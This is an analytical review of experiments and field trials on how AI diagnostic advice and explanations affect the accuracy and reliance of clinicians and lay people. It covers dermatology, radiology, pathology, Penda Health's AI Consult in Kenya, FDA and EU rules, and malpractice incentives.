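Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 12 photographs of skin to each of 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Each participant saw one of four displays, chosen at random:

- the AI's diagnosis with a confidence figure
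- the diagnosis with a heat map
- the diagnosis with similar images that had the same label
- the diagnosis with short written reasons

An image classifier made the diagnoses. Xu and colleagues gave each one to GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images, and told it to explain the diagnosis from visible features. The explanations therefore supported the classifier's diagnosis even when it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may also have made the text sound confident.

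Lay people had to decide whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The table shows how its advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
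| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, as the persuasion view predicts. Compared with the diagnosis alone, neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own, but the two together were (p = 0.035).

Lay people also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the reasons. Three dermatologists had rated all the explanations in advance, and when the AI was right, written reasons they had rated as poor still improved accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly matched images did. In one misleading case, the classifier called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma. The written reason was that the mole's two halves did not match, which was roughly true and is a recognised warning sign of melanoma.

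Lay people were still more accurate overall with written reasons than with the diagnosis alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. The reasons raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, written reasons would still improve overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3).

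### Why the physicians' results are hard to interpret

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases without patient histories and entered up to three diagnoses, in order of likelihood. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. On their own, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and the AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

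| Display | Change in physicians' accuracy (first diagnosis) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +25.8 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 points |
| Similar images | +21.0 points |
| Written reasons | +17.7 points |

Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, correctly reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the gap between the diagnosis alone and written reasons was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points whichever display they saw, and none of these changes was significant.

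Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the physicians resilient to wrong advice. Xu told Zewe that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. But the physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong, so their accuracy could not have fallen by much more than 11.5 points even if they had accepted every wrong suggestion. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled with no change in accuracy.

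The lay results don't have this problem, because lay people started at 69.7% and had only two options, so rejecting a wrong suggestion automatically gave them the right answer. A physician who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the right diagnosis among dozens. Xu and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups directly.

The physicians may simply have been reluctant to put the AI's answer first. With its help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. When the AI was right, they ranked its diagnosis first at most about 40% of the time. They were more willing to include it among their three diagnoses, since the right one appeared there in about 60% of cases. Such general caution would protect them from wrong advice but would also make them under-rely on correct advice.

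The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could be valuable even if written reasons do not improve the first diagnosis, because a doctor who knows when they may be wrong can ask a colleague or order a biopsy.

Comparing physicians with medical students is a fairer test of expertise because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (p = 0.037). People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less (p = 0.005).

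These results support the idea that expertise protects people, but the "deferential" label is a poor measure of deference on such a hard task. Each participant saw only two or three wrong suggestions. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of missing all of those cases and being labeled deferential. The label therefore partly measures skill, which also weakens the finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI, because less skilled people are more likely to get the label whatever they think of the AI.

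### Whether seeing the AI first made people more deferential

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. About half answered before seeing it and could then change their answer. The others saw the advice immediately, then reviewed their answer with the advice hidden.

| Group | Final accuracy when people answered first, compared with seeing the AI first |
|---|---|
| Lay people | 0.5 points higher (p = 0.65) |
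| Physicians | 2.0 points lower (p = 0.57) |

Seeing the AI's advice first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The share of lay people who deferred to the AI was an average of 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw its advice first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the advice came with written reasons. None of these differences was statistically significant in either group after adjustment.

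Some accounts of the study make a stronger claim, but the cautious wording of the *Nature Medicine* abstract fits the results better. That abstract, which appears in Stanford's *All Publications*, says only that seeing the AI's answer first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see. The preprint's abstract says that this order led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, describes clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when the AI came first.

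The comparison may have understated the effect of order, because participants who saw the AI first had a second chance to think without it, which doctors using ordinary software don't get. Still, the experiment gives little direct support for having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice, which is one form of cognitive forcing.

### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the experiment as some of the main evidence on automation bias.

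| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still far less often than when the suggestion was correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, cites the study as evidence that even the most experienced readers are vulnerable.

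The experiment tested suggestions, not explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped the radiologists or misled them further. It also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones instead of with no AI. Some of the 36.8-point gap for the very experienced group may therefore reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

A later radiology experiment did include readings without AI, and its most experienced readers resisted wrong advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

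| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| Very experienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

All three groups did about equally well alone, so the very experienced readers had plenty of room to get worse. Low starting accuracy therefore can't explain the result, though it might for Xu's physicians. But with only nine readers, one unusually trusting or sceptical person could change a whole row.

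### Time pressure

Clinicians under time pressure might rely on advice more because checking it takes time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing. If an estimate is too high, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

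The experts made each estimate first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

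The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from it. Goddard found rates of 6% to 11% in earlier studies, also measured as a share of all decisions.

Time pressure made the errors resulting from these reversals larger, but did not make the reversals more common. It also increased the AI's influence on the experts' final estimates, although their own earlier estimates still carried slightly more weight.

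Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimated 27% in the first round might easily say 23% two weeks later, which would cross the threshold. No group repeated the task without AI, so the experiment can't show how often this happened.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who were more confident in their first estimates. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. But relying on the AI less isn't the same as being better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

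### Trainees, qualified clinicians and training in AI

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians at different stages of training. The study's tool underlines behaviours in a child's medical notes that match the criteria for autism, then suggests whether the child has it. Eleven clinicians who had completed medical training and ten who had not each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without. The table shows how often they made the right decision with the tool.

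| Clinicians | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 69% (11 of 16) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Training completed | 56% (9 of 16) | 67% (4 of 6) |

The pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and Leroy and colleagues suggest that qualified clinicians resist wrong suggestions better but may also be too sceptical of correct ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is very thin. All the wrong suggestions concerned just two children, and the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes stating that the child had autism. Without that case, only four decisions remain, two by trainees, who got both wrong, and two by qualified clinicians, who got both right.

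In the spoiled case, the notes contained the diagnosis, but the tool suggested that the child did not have autism. Only two of the six clinicians who used the tool made the right decision. Only three of the six who worked without it were right, so the suggestion was not the only reason clinicians missed the sentence that gave the diagnosis.

The clinicians were about as confident when the tool was wrong as when it was right, so underlining the evidence apparently didn't help them notice the tool's mistakes. This isn't surprising, because underlining draws attention to behaviours the software has recognised, while the clue to a missed diagnosis may be in a sentence it didn't underline.

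Leroy and colleagues recommend training clinicians in AI literacy, meaning how AI systems work and fail. Such training may be worthwhile, but a hospital can't rely on it alone to protect against wrong advice. Sánchez includes a randomised trial in which physicians who had received AI-literacy training were still misled by wrong advice from a language model. Because all the physicians had received the training, the trial doesn't show whether it made them less vulnerable.

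### What might reconcile the results

The skin and mammogram experiments disagree partly because their tasks differed in difficulty. Wrong advice can lower accuracy much more among radiologists who can grade most mammograms correctly than among doctors who are usually wrong without help. Xu's experiment may therefore have missed harm that would have appeared on easier cases. But task difficulty can't explain why very experienced readers resisted incorrect advice that an aneurysm was present, while very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong mammogram grades.

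Doctors might resist wrong advice better if they form their own answer before seeing it, but this doesn't reliably protect them. Xu compared answering before and after seeing the advice, and found no clear improvement in final accuracy from answering first. The physicians in Chanda's experiment always answered first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

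The radiology results fit best with the idea that readers are misled when the AI's error is believable to them. Two of the AI's false aneurysms were a funnel-shaped widening at the start of an artery and an artery that split in two and rejoined. Both can look like an aneurysm to a beginner, but an experienced reader can recognise them as something else. A mammogram grade depends more on judgement, so an expert may find no single feature that proves a suggested grade wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 article on medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more when its advice is harder to check.

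If this is right, expertise protects clinicians from errors they know how to recognise, but much less from errors that look reasonable to an expert. In a wound diagnosis study cited by Leroy and colleagues, specialist training and experience as a physician reduced agreement with wrong advice but did not eliminate it, which fits this account. However, none of these experiments deliberately varied how believable the errors were. The account is inferred from studies that used different tasks, so it needs a direct test.

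### Can one explanation suit every clinician?

Xu and colleagues suggest giving lay people explanations that encourage comparison, such as similar images. For clinicians, they suggest a short rationale in routine cases and more evidence when the clinician's diagnosis differs from the AI's.

The results give only limited support to this advice. When the AI was wrong, lay people lost 17.0 points if they saw similar images and 14.6 if they saw the diagnosis alone, so the display without an explanation was the least harmful. Among physicians, no display was clearly better than another. The contrast between lay people and doctors is also weak evidence on whether a hospital should show junior and senior doctors different screens.

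Years of practice would be a poor basis for choosing which explanation screen to show a doctor. The physicians in Xu's study averaged six years of practice but could rarely identify the skin diseases it tested from a photograph. A senior heart specialist reading a rash may need the same support as a student. A system that adapts its explanations to the doctor would have to estimate how well that doctor handles this kind of case, which is much harder than looking up a job title.

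A study could show more about which clinicians are misled by giving students, general physicians and specialists the same cases. The researchers should choose cases that most participants can solve alone, so that wrong advice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Before the experiment, independent specialists could sort the AI's errors into those with a recognisable flaw and those that look reasonable. Participants would see the AI's diagnosis either with or without written reasons, and half of them would give their own answer before seeing it. The researchers should record whether participants adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, because accuracy doesn't change when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another.

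If specialists resisted only the errors with a recognisable flaw, differences in how believable the errors were would explain why existing studies conflict. If they also resisted errors without such a flaw, while still accepting correct advice, expertise would protect them more generally. If they rejected correct advice as often as wrong advice, they would be cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

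Such a study would need to be large because it has to compare an explanation's effect in one group with its effect in another. Suppose clinicians accept half of all wrong advice, and written reasons raise this to 60% among students but have no effect on specialists. The researchers would need about 780 independent decisions on wrong advice in each of four groups (students and specialists, each with and without written reasons) to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each person made ten such decisions, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 148 people, or roughly 590 in total. Testing the two kinds of error and the two orders with the same precision would require more people.

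Finding that many specialists would be difficult but probably not impossible, since Xu and colleagues recruited 473 physicians and students.

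## Does the evidence hold in real clinics, and what do regulators require?

Most of the experiments described so far used invented patients or stored images. Accepting a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody, and participants usually finished within a few hours. Hospitals need to know whether an explanation would have the same effect on a busy ward after six months of use. Regulators have to decide how much evidence of this developers must provide.

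### What written cases leave out

In a vignette study, every participant gets the same facts and the researchers know the right answer, so they can easily count how often participants accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. But participants read one case at a time, whereas a ward doctor may see a warning while answering a nurse's question. Experiments may therefore overestimate how well explanations help clinicians catch errors.

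Responsibility for a real patient may make doctors check advice more carefully, and in a clinic they can do things that a vignette rarely allows, such as returning to the bedside, repeating a blood test or phoning a colleague. But fear of blame may also make them follow advice they doubt.

Short experiments also can't show what happens after months with the same system. Clinicians might stop reading the explanations, or they might learn where the system fails, although the doctors Vinas and colleagues tested did not.

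Many experiments make a quarter or half of the advice wrong, because researchers need enough errors to study. In a Kenyan trial described below, experts judged only 42 of 1,000 urgent alerts unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, a clinician who gets five urgent alerts a day would see a bad one about once a week. Clinicians who rarely see errors could accept a larger share of wrong advice than participants in experiments do.

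### A simulated consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, which answered only what the doctor asked. In a randomly chosen 140 of the 260 consultations, the doctor could see an AI assistant that followed the conversation, updated a list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations.

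Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it, a statistically significant difference after adjustment. Their first diagnosis was right in 56% of consultations with the assistant and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistake on their own. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's top suggestion. The second row is based on the assumption that this suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations.

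| Assistant's suggestion | Doctor agreed when it was visible | Doctor agreed when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors agreed with wrong suggestions 57% of the time when they saw them, but they reached the same wrong diagnoses 40% of the time when the suggestions were hidden, so the 57% overstates over-reliance. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 17 percentage points when it was wrong and 18 when it was right. Several earlier experiments also found that acceptance rose but judgement did not improve. The rise for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the adjusted estimate ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 37. Because the assistant always gave its reasons, the study can't show what effect the reasons had.

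Cusacovich and colleagues call the study a stress test. They chose difficult cases, and the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations. The doctors worked from home in a quiet room and could not consult guidelines or colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that virtual patients can't fully reproduce pain, anxiety, ambiguous examination findings or the consequences of a live decision. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

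### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and treat patients themselves. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends clinicians' notes to the language model GPT-4o and displays the model's feedback.

The first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, responded only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians said in interviews that they grew more confident in the tool over time. They often skipped it when a case seemed familiar, so they had no help if they were confident but wrong.

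Clinicians could choose between a short summary and a fuller response. Use of the fuller response alone peaked at 22% of AI-assisted visits in June and fell to 9% in September, while use of the summary grew. These figures suggest that when a tool offers a brief explanation with optional detail, as many designers recommend, experienced users may seldom open the detail.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the review of 1,469 records discussed earlier, examined this version and reported that clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of harmful recommendations but only 22% of beneficial ones. (The beneficial changes removed a risk completely in 67 encounters and partly in 51.) Taken at face value, these adoption rates mean that clinicians were worse than chance at telling good advice from bad.

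The comparison is misleading, though. Most of the serious cases the researchers audited involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians who kept such a plan would count as adopting harmful advice, whereas adopting beneficial advice meant changing the plan. The gap may partly reflect reluctance to change a decision. At follow-up, the researchers found no patient harmed by the harmful recommendations.

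### Changing the interface in use

In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that checks the notes automatically. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that Penda found during testing and early use.

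| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | Check the notes whenever the clinician leaves a section |
| Red alerts appeared for missing details that clinicians rarely recorded | Make the threshold for red more lenient |
| Moderate concerns never reached the clinician | Add the yellow bell |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | Add the green tick |
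| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Stop acknowledgements from starting a new check |
| Responses were slow when many clinicians used the tool | Cut the average wait to under three seconds |

These changes affected when advice appeared, how much it interrupted clinicians and how long they waited for it, but did not make the model's reasons more persuasive or accurate. Penda discovered how serious the delays were only by watching clinicians at work, which supports testing with users after launch as well as before.

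Penda measured how clinicians responded to the alerts by counting visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the notes still found a serious concern. Half the clinicians in each clinic could see the alerts, while the software ran silently for the others. At first, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

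The improvement can't be attributed to the interface alone, because Penda also coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. After this campaign began, independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. During the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

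The "left in red" rate is also a poor measure of appropriate reliance, because it counts every unresolved alert as a failure even if the alert is wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything and could not keep medicine down. Ranking clinicians by this rate rewards them for satisfying such alerts. Reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, so clinicians who left an alert unresolved had often made no serious mistake.

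The physicians also found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits that ended with a green tick. The tick could have reassured clinicians who should have reconsidered, but these figures don't show whether it did.

Clinicians who don't follow an alert may have missed it rather than rejected it. Early in the rollout, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. Red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

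### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the second version in a randomised trial from April to July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, where failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

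Experts did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. Some benefits could also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credited the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Missing the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within 14 days.

The trial also provides rare field evidence on how clinicians respond to good and bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged whether the clinician had followed each one. The results below come from the counts in the trial's flow diagram.

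| Experts' rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Clinicians at least partly followed 78% of the appropriate alerts and 60% of the unsafe or inappropriate ones. They could apparently tell the two apart to some extent, though 42 bad alerts are too few for a precise estimate. Because most alerts were sound, clinicians rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice (206 cases compared with 25). The experts considered only 18 of the 232 complete rejections justified, although clinicians may have had reasons they didn't write down.

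These results support the view that under-reliance deserves more attention, at least for this tool. They don't show how the reasons in the alerts affected clinicians, because everyone in the AI group saw the whole tool. Field evidence on AI-enabled decision support is also limited, and Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, describe the effects of such systems on decisions and patients as uncertain.

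### The American test of independent review

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The agency issued the guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29.

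The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that one criterion excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals. A system that reads chest X-rays is therefore a device whether or not it shows a heat map. Two other criteria require the software to work with medical information and to support a health professional's decisions.

The fourth criterion concerns explanations. According to *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, a summary by another law firm, Haynes Boone, the software's purpose must include letting the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The CITI Program, a research training provider, lists what the FDA recommends that developers disclose in plain language, including the intended patients, the data used, the validation results, known limitations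 and the patient-specific factors behind the output.

The FDA also warns about automation bias, especially in urgent situations. Software for time-critical decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because clinicians have no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The National Law Review says the agency also considers how automated the software is. A sepsis warning could therefore count as a device even if it comes with a full explanation. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

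The fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require developers to measure how often clinicians accept wrong ones. This is a serious weakness, because clinicians in the 2015 balance study could review the basis and still accepted most of the wrong diagnoses. Validation results and known limitations would give clinicians more information, but some physicians in Hussain's study misread such information. An explanation can therefore help exempt software from device regulation without any evidence that it helps clinicians catch errors.

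### Usability tests and European rules

Regulators expect more of software that counts as a medical device. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA advises manufacturers to identify tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, then watch representative users perform them under realistic conditions. It suggests testing at least 15 people from each distinct user group. The international usability standard IEC 62366-1 also calls for testing the interface during design and again once it is finished.

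A manufacturer could include wrong recommendations in these tests, but neither document sets an acceptable rate of over-reliance. The tests are also better at finding confusing screens than at measuring how often clinicians accept wrong advice. If 15 clinicians each saw two wrong recommendations and together accepted 15 of the 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%, even if all 30 decisions were independent.

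The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. It classes many medical AI systems as high-risk because they are devices that need an outside assessment. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

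The trial of AI-trained physicians that Sánchez describes suggests that being aware of automation bias isn't enough to avoid it. The two articles require information and the means of oversight, but not a count of how often users accept wrong advice. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use, comes closer to recommending such a count. Researchers who follow it report how far users agreed with the system and why they departed from its recommendations. If they also reported agreement separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, readers could see whether clinicians told the two apart. But the guideline applies only when someone chooses to run a study, and it doesn't control which products reach clinicians.

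### How malpractice risk favours acceptance

Even a clinician who recognises wrong advice may follow it for legal protection. In November 2026, Bettelheim reported on research with mock jurors about radiologists who miss something AI has found. The main experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 and had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

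In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient. Jurors were less likely to blame radiologists when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

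These results give doctors a reason to accept a flag they believe is false. Suppose a radiologist is 97% sure that a flagged spot is harmless. An unnecessary follow-up scan has little effect on the radiologist, although it may cost the patient money and cause worry. Dismissing the flag carries a 3% chance of missing a disease that the software had pointed out. A better explanation might improve the radiologist's judgement, raising their certainty to 99%, without changing the decision to order the scan.

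Agreeing with a negative AI result also offers some legal protection. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to hold radiologists liable when the radiologists agreed with the AI's interpretation. A radiologist who is slightly suspicious of a scan the AI has called normal therefore has less legal reason to investigate it.

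Some measures could weaken this pressure. Mock jurors blamed radiologists less when they learned the AI's error rate. They also blamed a radiologist less if the radiologist had read the scan twice, even though the mistake was the same. Real courts may decide differently, however, and there are few legal precedents.

The American Medical Association wants laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The effect on clinicians' reliance on AI would depend on the wording. If the laws protected clinicians who followed wrong advice but not those who rejected correct advice, clinicians would have an even stronger reason to accept whatever the system recommended.
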